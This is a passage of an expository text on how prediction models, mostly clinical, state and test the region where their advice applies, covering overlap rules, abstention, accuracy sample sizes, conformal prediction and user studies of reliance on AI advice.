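The first case study used data from an American job training trial, combined with records of people outside the trial. Only people who met the trial's entry criteria could have received the training, so the correct region was roughly known. OverRule's rules had a balanced accuracy of 88%, which is the average of two shares: the people inside the region that the rules included, and the people outside it that they excluded. The propensity model behind the rules scored 96%, and the older method scored 80% with the same model. The rules contained 21 conditions and excluded people with combinations of traits missing from the data, such as a high income but no degree.

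The second study compared high and low doses of opioid painkillers after surgery. The rules covered only 27% of patients, so for the other 73% the insurance records offered little basis for comparing the doses. When Oberst and colleagues changed the settings to find more of the missing combinations, they got 12 overlap rules that covered 36% of patients. The largest group had had surgery on muscles, bones or joints. Another had had surgery on the nervous system but no maternity procedure, and several rules concerned back or neck pain. One rule for the populated region stated that no men had had maternity surgery, which is true but of little use to surgeons.

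Two surgeons and a medical student discussed the original rules. Before seeing the rules, they said which patients they expected to get both high and low doses, and the rules mostly matched their expectations. They were puzzled that the rules separated heart patients who had also had urinary or genital surgery from those who had not. Part of the explanation was that hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures, so a doctor who took the rule literally would have misunderstood it. The student thought that a catheter might indicate more serious heart surgery. The clinicians also struggled with a version that described the patients outside the region, because it contained too many double negatives.

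The third study concerned a guideline on antibiotics for uncomplicated urinary infections in women. Developers can evaluate a guideline on patients who were likely to receive the treatments it would recommend for them, even if other treatments were unlikely. OverRule found that 64% of about 65,000 patients from two medical centres met this condition. This group included 96% of the patients who clearly met the guideline's criteria, but those patients made up only 21% of the total. An infectious disease specialist recognised the group as mainly outpatients and uncomplicated hospital cases, although some of the excluded illnesses, such as heart failure, made less sense. Oberst and colleagues conclude that doctors follow the guideline for more patients than it was written for, but the rules can't show whether the doctors are right to do so.

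### What overlap cannot show

A comparison can be unfair even with perfect overlap. *So Many Choices* (2025), a guide to methods for comparing treatments, lists a separate assumption of "no unobserved confounding", meaning that no unrecorded difference between patients affects both their treatment and their outcome. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* adds that researchers can partly check overlap in the data but can't check this assumption in the same way.

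Take the 250 patients aged 65 or over with a saturation of 92% or more, of whom doctors admitted 150. Suppose 100 of the 250 are frail, which doctors can see but nobody records. Frail patients have a 30% risk of death and the others 10%, wherever they are treated:

| | Admitted | Deaths | Treated at home | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 90 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| Not frail | 60 | 6 | 90 | 9 |
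| Total | 150 | 33 (22%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |

Admission does not change anyone's risk of death here, but developers who see only the totals would conclude that it nearly doubles that risk. They could not detect this error from the propensity score of 0.60.

Recording frailty would correct the comparison but reduce the overlap. Frail patients in this group have a propensity score of 0.90, which is at the limit of the rule of thumb, and recording one more detail that influences doctors' decisions could push some of them past it. Recording more details makes comparisons fairer but may leave developers with fewer patients to compare. Randomised trials avoid this trade-off because chance decides who gets which treatment, but only for the kinds of patients who enter them.

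### Warning, abstaining and handing over

When a case falls outside the boundary, software can still give its answer with a warning. Odor-Sight does this by showing users whether each compound is inside the domain. That seems fine for a chemist who can test the compound. It is riskier in a hospital, because models can give confident predictions for unfamiliar patients. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) warns that this confidence may lead users to overestimate the evidence.

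The software can also *abstain*, which means giving no answer. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, developed a short rule for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in billions per litre, and the monocyte distribution width (MDW), which measures how much another type varies in size:

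- MDW above 24.1: sepsis.
- MDW of 24.1 or below and neutrophils of 8.6 or below: no sepsis.
- MDW of 20.5 or below and neutrophils above 8.6: no sepsis.
- Otherwise: no answer.

The sepsis rule gave no answer for 10% of about 450 emergency patients in Palermo whose data were not used to build it. The published percentages imply that 21 of these patients had sepsis, and that the rule identified 17, missed one and gave no answer for three. It found 94% of the sepsis cases for which it gave an answer, but only 81% of all sepsis cases. Patients who got no answer seem to have had sepsis more often than average, so a hospital shouldn't take "no answer" to mean that a patient probably doesn't have sepsis.

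Models can abstain more often on patients from other hospitals and wards. Campagner and colleagues also tested five larger models on such patients, letting them abstain when their confidence was too low. The models answered for more than 70% of patients in most tests, but in three tests one of the models gave no answer for between 30% and 50%. All the tests used old records, so no doctor had to deal with the patients left without an answer.

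A model may have low confidence about a borderline patient who resembles hundreds in the data, so low confidence doesn't necessarily mean the data lack similar patients. Rule-based models can also encounter patients to whom none of their rules apply. This happened in 10 cases in *An Explainable Fuzzy Framework for Assessing Preeclampsia Classification* (2025), which concerns a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The model gave no answer for those cases, and all the answers it did give in that test were correct.

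Withholding a prediction is safe only if someone else assesses the case. *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* (2025) describes models for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. To avoid wrongly reassuring people, the developers used two cut-offs and withheld the prediction for anyone between them. Many people got no prediction, and the developers recommend that they join a normal screening programme with experts, so the models save work only on the clear cases.

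COMPOSER, a sepsis model that two emergency departments in San Diego have used, rejects cases unlike its training data. These may involve unusual patients or typing errors. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it partly because such models do worse in hospitals with unfamiliar patients or different gaps in their records (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a newer version, which sends cases with uncertain scores to a language model that considers 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 17% in relative terms after the departments introduced COMPOSER as part of a programme to improve care. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the rejections contributed.

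Whichever response developers choose, the software should give the reason for it, because the doctor's next step depends on that reason. If the readings are unlike any in the data, the doctor should first check for a typing error. If the score is borderline, another blood test may resolve the uncertainty. If nearly all similar patients got the same treatment, that treatment is probably the sensible default, unless the doctor knows of a reason to depart from it.

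## Testing a stated boundary

Suppose a hospital buys the invented admission model as finished software, and its screen shows "Applies to patients aged 65 or over with an oxygen saturation under 92%". The hospital may not know whether this condition came from a proof, sampling or a guess. It therefore has to test the same-output, data-support, accuracy and benefit claims separately, and the tests require more resources in roughly that order.

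### Checking the model and its records

Developers who can see inside the model can prove the same-output claim with a solver. Anyone else can feed the model new cases from the region and count the exceptions. The cases have to be new because the program that found the rule chose it based on how well it did on the old ones. Dasgupta and colleagues ran this kind of check on income data. An anchor with a precision threshold of 0.95 covered 1,690 people in the test data, and the model gave 1,655 of them (98%) the same output.

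A system that writes a separate condition for every patient is harder to test as a whole, because testers can compare outputs only when a condition applies to at least two of the sampled cases. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true agreement was 100%. For a tree with 2,048 end points, the estimate needed 4,300 cases to reach even 90%. They also proved that if every case gets its own explanation, no finite sample is enough to distinguish a system that is always faithful to the model from one that is faithful half the time. Short, general conditions are therefore easier to check and to read.

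The new cases should resemble the hospital's own patients, since a rule such as "65 or over" can hold in one hospital and fail in another. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent of four explanation methods in one population, and SHAP was in the other.

For the data-support claim, the hospital should ask how many development records meet the condition. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes a decision tree for heart disease that puts two groups of patients at low risk. One group had 1,519 training records and the other had 19, but patients in both groups would see the same model accuracy, 92%. If nobody in either group had developed the disease, the 95% upper limit on the risk would be about 0.2% for the large group and 15% for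 the small one.

### How many labelled cases an accuracy claim needs

To test accuracy, developers need patients who fall within the region and whose outcomes they know. To show with 95% confidence that the advice is correct for more than 95% of the region, they need 59 cases without a mistake, as with an anchor's precision, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The cases must be independent, so 59 readings from three patients would not qualify.

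A good model can easily fail this test. If its true accuracy in the region is 98%, it has only a 30% chance of getting 59 cases right in a row. Developers can allow a few mistakes if they collect more cases, but they have to choose both numbers beforehand. Otherwise they could keep adding cases until the model happened to pass.

| Mistakes allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true accuracy is 98% | Patients needed if the rule covers 2% |
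|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 2,950 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 4,650 |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 7,650 |

The last column shows why narrow rules are hard to test. If only one patient in 50 meets the condition, the developers have to go through an average of about 59 / 0.02 = 2,950 patients to find 59 who do. To be 95% sure of finding that many, they would need about 3,600.

Passing the test doesn't rule out rare disasters. Engineers use the same number, 59, when they simulate a system and take the highest result as a limit that 95% of results should stay below. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) warns that this method "does not exclude rare events". In its example, the highest of 59 results was about 45, but 234 of 1,000 repeated samples of 59 contained a higher result. Likewise, a model that makes a fatal mistake for 1% of the patients in a region would get through 59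 cases without a fatal mistake 55% of the time.

### Regions chosen for their results

The figure of 59 assumes that the developers chose one region before they looked at the results. Suppose instead that they try 20 regions, each with a true accuracy of exactly 95%, and report one that passes. Each region has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

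A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each region has to pass at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.0025 is 117. The correction works even if the regions overlap. Even with 2,200 candidates, n would rise only to 209.

However, developers often can't say how many candidates there were. A search program may discard thousands of rules, and the developers may have tried several versions of the program. They can avoid the problem by splitting the patients into two sets, choosing the region on one and testing it on the other. A region that looked good in the first set by luck has no advantage in the second, so there is only one test and 59 cases are enough again, however long the search was. This works only once, because if the region fails and the developers choose another, the test set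 has become part of the search.

### Both sides of the line

All these tests concern patients inside the region, but a boundary also implies something about patients outside it. For the same-output claim, the hospital can run the model on cases on either side of each cut-off. Crossing a cut-off doesn't always change the output, though. In the invented model, the age cut-off of 65 doesn't affect the output for confused patients with high urea.

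*From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a Taiwanese service that warns staff when a dialysis patient's blood pressure is likely to drop within an hour. The model's cut-off is a score of 0.35511, which the dashboard shows as 0.50. The output can change abruptly at this cut-off without an abrupt change in the patient's condition. In the test data, the service caught 85.8% of the drops and correctly gave no warning in 85.8% of the other cases. These figures combine obvious and borderline cases, but a nurse looking at a score of 0.51 on the dashboard would need the figure for borderline cases.

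Measurement error also makes the boundary less certain. Suppose a finger clip's readings vary around the true saturation with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Ignoring rounding, a patient whose true saturation is 91% would get a reading of 92% or more 31% of the time, and so would wrongly fall outside the condition. At a true saturation of 89%, the probability is 7%. Developers can find out how much this matters by measuring some patients twice and counting how often the recommendation changes. If it changes often, the software should ask for a second reading when the first is near the cut-off.

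If the boundary is meant to mark where the advice stops being accurate, the test should compare accuracy just inside it with accuracy just outside. That takes many borderline patients. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% at the boundary, a standard test needs about 140 patients on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If accuracy falls only to 90%, the test needs about 430 on each side.

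Few studies test the boundary itself. Clinical researchers usually report a model's accuracy across all patients or for a few familiar groups. For example, *Fertility, time to pregnancy, and pregnancy outcomes among women with recurrent miscarriages* compared predicted and observed rates of viable pregnancy for about 150 women under 35 and about 150 over 35. The rates agreed in both groups. This is useful evidence about the model, but 35 was just a convenient dividing line, and most of the women were probably not close to it.

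One of the clearest tests comes from toxicology. *A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data* predicts whether chemicals act on the thyroid receptor and flags the predictions it considers unreliable. The developers tried it on 1,812 new substances, of which 111 were outside the range of the training data. These are the results for the rest:

| | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
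| Flagged as unreliable | 7 | 177 | 3.8% |
| Not flagged | 5 | 1,512 | 0.3% |

Flagged predictions were wrong about 12 times as often as unflagged ones, so the boundary helps identify mistakes. But it missed five of the 12 mistakes, and 96% of the predictions it flagged were correct. Whether catching the other seven mistakes justifies checking every flagged substance in the laboratory depends on what each check costs.

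In medicine, *ImmunoResponse Predictor* predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Its developers used two measures of how closely a group of patients resembles the training data, and compared both with the model's accuracy in four outside groups:

| Patients | Accuracy | Similarity, recommended measure | Similarity, other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 69% | 74% | 70% |
| 58 | 83% | 76% | 60% |
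| 11 | 86% | 71% | 73% |
| 89 | 53% | Below 60% | 73% |

The recommended measure correctly identified the group with the worst predictions, while the other measure rated that group as highly as any. But the developers recommended it after seeing these results, which covered only four groups, so the measure needs testing on new groups. A group inside the boundary could still get poor predictions. In the group of 94, 72 patients did not respond, so predicting "no response" for everyone would have been right 77% of the time, compared with 69% for the model.

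### Groups hidden inside a region

An overall accuracy figure can hide a small group for whom the advice is usually wrong, as it did for patients with chronic lung disease. If such a group makes up 3% of the region, a sample of 59 patients has a 17% chance of including nobody from it, and the test might then find no mistakes.

Developers can test such groups separately if they have recorded who belongs to them, but the number of patients needed grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 groups. At 59 patients each, that is about 60,000 patients, and correcting for 1,024 tests raises the total to about 199,000. Choosing a few groups beforehand for medical reasons is more practical. If the stated condition is based on oxygen saturation, people with chronic lung disease should be one of those groups.

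Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, show that adding personal data can make predictions more accurate on average but less accurate for a particular group. They trained models with and without patients' age group and race to predict whether intensive care patients would stay more than three days. Including age group and race reduced the error rate by 0.26 percentage points across 13,337 patients, but raised it by 2.16 points, or about 15 more mistakes, for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45.

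The loss in that group could itself be chance. Cornelis and colleagues derive the smallest group size for which a test could reliably show that every group gains at least ε. For a yes-or-no prediction and k yes-or-no personal facts, it is

m = log[1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)²] / log(1 + ε²)

where v is the highest acceptable probability that the test gives the wrong answer. They wanted to detect a gain of 0.2 percentage points with v at 25%. With two facts, and so four groups, the formula gives about 402,000 patients per group. With 696 per group, no test could reliably detect a gain smaller than about 5 points. Developers who say that their model works equally well for every group may simply have too few patients to notice that it doesn't.

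### Other hospitals and later years

A stated condition that passes every test in one hospital can fail in another because the patients are different or because staff record their data differently. CLL-TIM is a Danish model that predicts whether people newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. It also gives its confidence in each prediction. In *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024) moved the model from a research database to a hospital record system and tested it on 1,099 later patients.

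The new patients were somewhat older, and 41% of them had an infection or treatment within two years, compared with 33% before. The records changed more. An important genetic marker was missing for 91% of patients, up from 21%, and a general fitness score was missing for all of them. Doctors had mostly recorded these facts, but in a form the software couldn't read.

As a result, only 25% of the predictions were high-confidence. These scored 0.500 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.289 for all the predictions together. The higher score is encouraging, but the confidence limit excluded three quarters of the patients.

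The hospital has to keep testing after installation. Liu and colleagues want it to specify in advance what counts as an unacceptable decline and what staff will do about it. A simple plan for a region with 95% accuracy is to check each new batch of 59 patients and raise an alarm at seven or more mistakes. If accuracy hasn't changed, about 3% of batches would cause a false alarm. If it has fallen to 85%, each batch has about an 80% chance of triggering the alarm. But if a rule covers 2% of patients, a small hospital could take years to fill one batch.

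### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a way of attaching a guaranteed error rate to almost any model. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The common version works like this:

1. Train the model on some of the records and keep n others for calibration.
2. Give each calibration patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the model was surprised.
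3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, list every outcome whose score would be at most q.

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and α is 0.1, so q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.7, the program lists every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 85% probability of needing hospital care gets the set "needs hospital care". A patient with a 60% probability gets a set containing both "needs hospital care" and "doesn't".

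The guarantee holds because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the calibration scores, ignoring ties, and 90 of those places are at or below q. It holds even for a bad model, which just produces larger sets. It requires the patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the new patients come from a different population.

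Under a 90% guarantee, definite answers can be right less than 90% of the time. A set that contains both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the mistakes may be among the patients with definite answers. If 40 of 100 patients get both outcomes and ten of the other 60 get the wrong one, the sets are right for 90% of patients, but the definite answers are right for only 83%.

Larger sets are safer but less useful. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, chose a target of 80% because 90% or 95% would have given many more patients a set containing both answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with several experts' labels for the same cells. The sets reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely.

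According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), developers have rarely used the method for clinical risk models based on tables of patient data, where conditions such as "65 or over" make most sense. Results elsewhere show how much exchangeability matters. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, sets with a target of 95% included the right answer for only about 85% of pancreatic cancer patients from another study. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated its sets on 1,000 images from the new source. On another 1,000, the sets included the right answer for 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% of images, against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. A hospital that wants to rely on the guarantee should therefore calibrate on its own patients.

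### Guarantees for individuals and for named groups

The guarantee is an average over all possible cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using a method that is right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for the others. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a milder example from a test on 4,900 pneumonia images. The standard method reached exactly its 90% target overall, but 84.2% for one class of image and 92.0% for the other.

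Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them, but nobody can give a useful one without assumptions about the data. If age, saturation and the other features are continuous, the data almost certainly contain nobody with exactly the new patient's values, and outcomes at those values could be very different from outcomes nearby. Earlier work had proved that any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length. One method meets the guarantee for every patient but is useless, because it gives a range covering every possible outcome 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise.

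Barber and colleagues ask whether a method can keep a weaker promise, that its ranges will be right for at least 95% of patients in any group that makes up at least 10% of all patients, however the group is defined. A method can do this by making its ranges right for at least 99.5% of all patients, because they are then wrong for at most 0.5 / 10 = 5% of any such group. But ranges that are right 99.5% of the time are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later methods that give only approximate guarantees or add assumptions about the data.

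The promise becomes practical if the developers name the groups beforehand. In *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, the program calculates a separate q from the calibration patients in each group. The guarantee then holds within each group if its new patients are exchangeable with its calibration patients. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) tested this on predictions of changes in the volume of parts of the brain. Ranges calibrated on all patients together missed their target in most patient groups, while ranges calibrated within each group reached it consistently.

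The patients who meet a stated condition can be one of these groups. The hospital could calibrate on patients aged 65 or over with a saturation under 92%, and promise that the prediction sets will contain the correct answer for 95% of them. It would have to choose the condition before looking at the calibration data, and it would need at least 19 calibration patients who meet it. With fewer, the formula in step 3 gives a position past the end of the list of scores. The 95% is an average over the whole group, so it isn't guaranteed for those with chronic lung disease unless they are a named group too.

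Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that separate calibration can require sensitive facts about patients, and that protecting the most difficult group can make the sets larger for everybody. Their method keeps the standard guarantee. In their experiments, it reduced the differences between groups, with sets that were no larger or only slightly different in size. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) instead uses a second model to estimate how reliable the main model is for each patient, then calibrates separately for patients above and below chosen levels of reliability. This targets the patients most at risk of a wrong answer, but a doctor can't check whether a patient belongs to such a group as easily as they can check the patient's age.

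### Trials of the recommendation

None of these methods tests whether patients do better when doctors follow the advice. The most direct test is a randomised trial among people who meet the condition, which needs many more patients than an accuracy test. If admission reduced deaths among these people from 12% to 8%, a trial would need about 880 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 2% of patients met the condition, researchers would have to screen about 88,000 to find enough. Hospital records can sometimes replace a trial, but only where doctors have treated similar patients differently and recorded why.

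CLL-TIM is one of the few models with a trial of this kind. Patients can enter if the model puts them at high risk with high confidence and they don't yet meet the usual criteria for treatment. The trial randomly assigns them to either two cancer drugs for three months or observation only. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register, it aims to find out whether the drugs reduce infections and the need for regular treatment. *Combination treatment for newly diagnosed CLL patients at high risk of infection* lists a planned enrolment of 212, and CLL Society's *Preventing Infections with Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax* (2025) reported that 15 patients had been randomised. Its preliminary data suggest that the drugs may restore some immune function, but they don't show that patients have fewer infections.

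Even a clear success would not show that the boundary is in the right place, because the trial excludes patients the model rates as low-risk. The drugs might help them just as much. To find out, the researchers would also have to randomise some patients outside the boundary.

If staff already follow a cut-off strictly, they can learn something about whether it is in the right place without running a trial. Suppose they admit patients with an oxygen saturation of 91% and send home those with 92%. The two groups are nearly identical, so comparing their outcomes gives an estimate of the effect of admission at the cut-off. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, fails if staff repeat a reading of 92% in the hope of getting 91%, or if other treatments depend on the same cut-off. If admission clearly helps patients at the cut-off, the hospital should consider raising the cut-off to admit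 more patients.

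## How people use stated conditions

A stated condition can pass every accuracy test and still be useless, because doctors may misread it, ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers can find this out only by giving people explanations and measuring what they do. Their experiments measure three outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output for new cases, whether they know when to rely on the model, and whether they make better decisions.

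In the earlier example of 1,000 patients who met the condition "65 or over and under 92%", the invented model was right about 840 patients, but only 30 of the 100 with chronic lung disease. A doctor who always followed the model would also be right about 840, even if they could predict its every output. If the doctor instead overruled it for those 100 patients and was right about 80 of them, the total would rise to 890. That gain comes entirely from knowing when to rely on the model. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice.

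### Predicting what the model will do

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors, the if-then rules that a program finds by sampling a model, they tested the first outcome with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student saw ten of a model's predictions about people's income or re-arrest, without explanations, and then tried to predict its output for ten new people. The student tried ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. The student then switched to the other dataset and the other kind of explanation, so everyone used both anchors and LIME's weights. Finally, the students predicted how a model would answer 20 questions about each of two photographs, before and after seeing explanations.

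Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each cell gives the share of cases that the students answered, followed by the share of those answers that were right:

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 55% right | 64%, 83% right | 40%, 62% right | 31%, 68% right |
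| One from LIME | 89%, 68% right | 55%, 98% right | 72%, 58% right | 54%, 76% right |
| One anchor | 43%, 100% right | 25%, 98% right | 32%, 93% right | 27%, 99% right |
| Two from LIME | 79%, 90% right | 63%, 73% right | | |
| Two anchors | 62%, 87% right | 45%, 96% right | | |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered. They were also faster, averaging 4 to 19 seconds per prediction, depending on the task, compared with 9 to 38 seconds with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

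However, students with anchors answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives roughly how many cases out of 100 the students got right. For the first photograph, students with LIME got about 41 right and 30 wrong, while students with anchors got about 30 right and 2 wrong. Students with LIME made more correct predictions in every comparison, and usually more mistakes too. Anchors are the better choice if a wrong prediction is much worse than an "I don't know", as it often would be in a hospital.

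Most of this advantage seems to come from stating when the explanation applies, not from the if-then format. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a user who applied LIME's weights only when the resulting prediction passed a confidence threshold, set so that the user would be as accurate as one with anchors. This user could predict about twice as many cases as an anchor user on the income data, but fewer than half as many on the loan data. However, the researchers set the threshold using the test answers, which a real user can't do.

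The study did not measure the other two outcomes. The students never had to judge whether the model was right about anyone's income. A doctor also has less need to predict the output, because the software shows it for every patient.

### Anchors in loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested whether anchors help people decide. They recruited 288 people online, most of whom knew little about lending, and asked them to accept or reject loan applications. Everyone practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. There were six groups:

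- No AI.
- The AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests, which was 83%.
- The same information plus three similar past applications.
- The same information plus SHAP scores.
- The same information plus an anchor, with its precision and coverage.
- The same information plus three counterfactuals.

The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right about only five of the final eight, which gave people three chances to follow a wrong recommendation.

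No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate. Counterfactuals and SHAP scores came closest, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.035, but Cau and Spano had set a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Anchors showed no sign of a benefit. But with about 48 people in each group and eight decisions each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 12 percentage points or more, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

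People followed the AI's advice much more often when its stated confidence was high, and this was an effect of the stated confidence. Among the final eight applications, however, the AI was right about only two of the four high-confidence ones and three of the four low-confidence ones.

An anchor supports only the same-output claim, so it isn't surprising that anchors didn't help. If the AI wrongly rejects an applicant, the anchor describes other applicants the AI would also reject, and looks just like the anchor for a correct rejection. The precision may even have misled people, who could easily have read "precision 96%" beside a rule as a 96% chance that the decision was right. In their comments, 12 participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that the rules were hard to understand or gave no reasoning.

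Rules may still be less misleading than some alternatives. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment on stock trading in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when it showed them similar examples than when it showed important features or rules.

### Teaching by example

People deciding when to rely on an AI need a different kind of condition, such as "the AI is good at questions about music". Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to help people discover such conditions. Participants read passages from Wikipedia and either answered a question about each one or let the AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest, so the researchers knew which conditions participants should learn.

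A program chose nine teaching examples, each with a surrounding region of similar questions for which the same choice was best. It added one example at a time, picking the one that should prevent the most mistakes if people treated similar questions alike. For each example, participants went through four steps:

1. Answer the question or leave it to the AI.
2. Find out the right answer and what the AI would have said.
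3. Look at two more examples, one just inside the region and one just outside, and at the words most typical of the region.
4. Write down a lesson about when to trust the AI.

The researchers divided 150 crowd workers equally between this course, a course with examples chosen using LIME, and no course. Everyone then took a test of 15 questions, on eight of which the AI was wrong. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match:

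| | Main course | LIME course | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when they left it to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The main course did not improve the overall score. People who took it were better at recognising which questions to answer themselves, but they also handed the AI more questions that it got wrong. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, because only the group without a course could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

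Half of the people on the main course wrote down the right lessons. They scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. This suggests that knowing the correct conditions helps, but the people who found them may have been more careful readers. Even the people who wrote the right lessons often ignored them, since they scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. Some of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. On the LIME course, 14 of the 50 people found the right lessons.

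### Rules written by a program

Since half the participants had failed to find the conditions, an obvious next step was to write the conditions for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that writes them. It looks for groups of cases where people tend to trust the AI too much or too little, so developers must first record how people answer alone and when they choose to use the AI.

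The program turns each case, such as a photograph of a road, into a long list of numbers e, in such a way that cases with similar descriptions get similar numbers. (The full method also includes the AI's output in the list.) A region consists of all cases for which

‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

where c is the centre of the region, w gives each number a weight, and γ is the radius. The program looks for the region with the largest gain,

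G = Σ [mistakes under people's usual habits − mistakes under the rule]

where the sum runs over the recorded cases in the region, and the rule is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". If people usually make 12 mistakes on the cases in a region and the AI makes 5, the rule "use the AI" has a gain of 7. The program also limits the size of each region and can require that the rule be the better choice for most of the cases in it. It then looks for another region that adds to the gain.

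A language model describes each region in words, because people couldn't use a list of numbers as a condition. The model gets captions of 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and drafts a description that distinguishes the two groups. The program then finds the outside case that best fits the draft and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model for a new draft. For a region of empty highways at night, the first draft didn't mention that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. Two rounds later, the description specified an uncongested highway.

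The descriptions are more precise when the language model is given cases from outside the set as well as inside it. For a set of photographs containing apples, the model wrote "fruit" when it was given only inside cases and "apple" when it was given both.

The regions are less reliable. Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AIs with known strengths and checked whether the program could recover them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. A description can therefore be clear and match its region well even when the region only loosely matches where the AI is reliable.

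The researchers then tested the rules on people in two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Some groups took lessons in which they tried an example from each region, found out who was right, and then read a description of the region and how accurate the AI and people were there. Other groups saw the rules on the screen while they worked, or had both the lessons and the on-screen rules. The traffic-light task had about 50 people in each group.

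| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI, after lessons, rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With the AI, no lessons, rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, a statistically significant gain, and people also worked faster. This is one of the few results in which teaching people conditions improved their decisions, and people working with the AI did better than either did alone. But another group, which practised with feedback on examples from a different program and read no descriptions, reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the descriptions may have added little to the practice.

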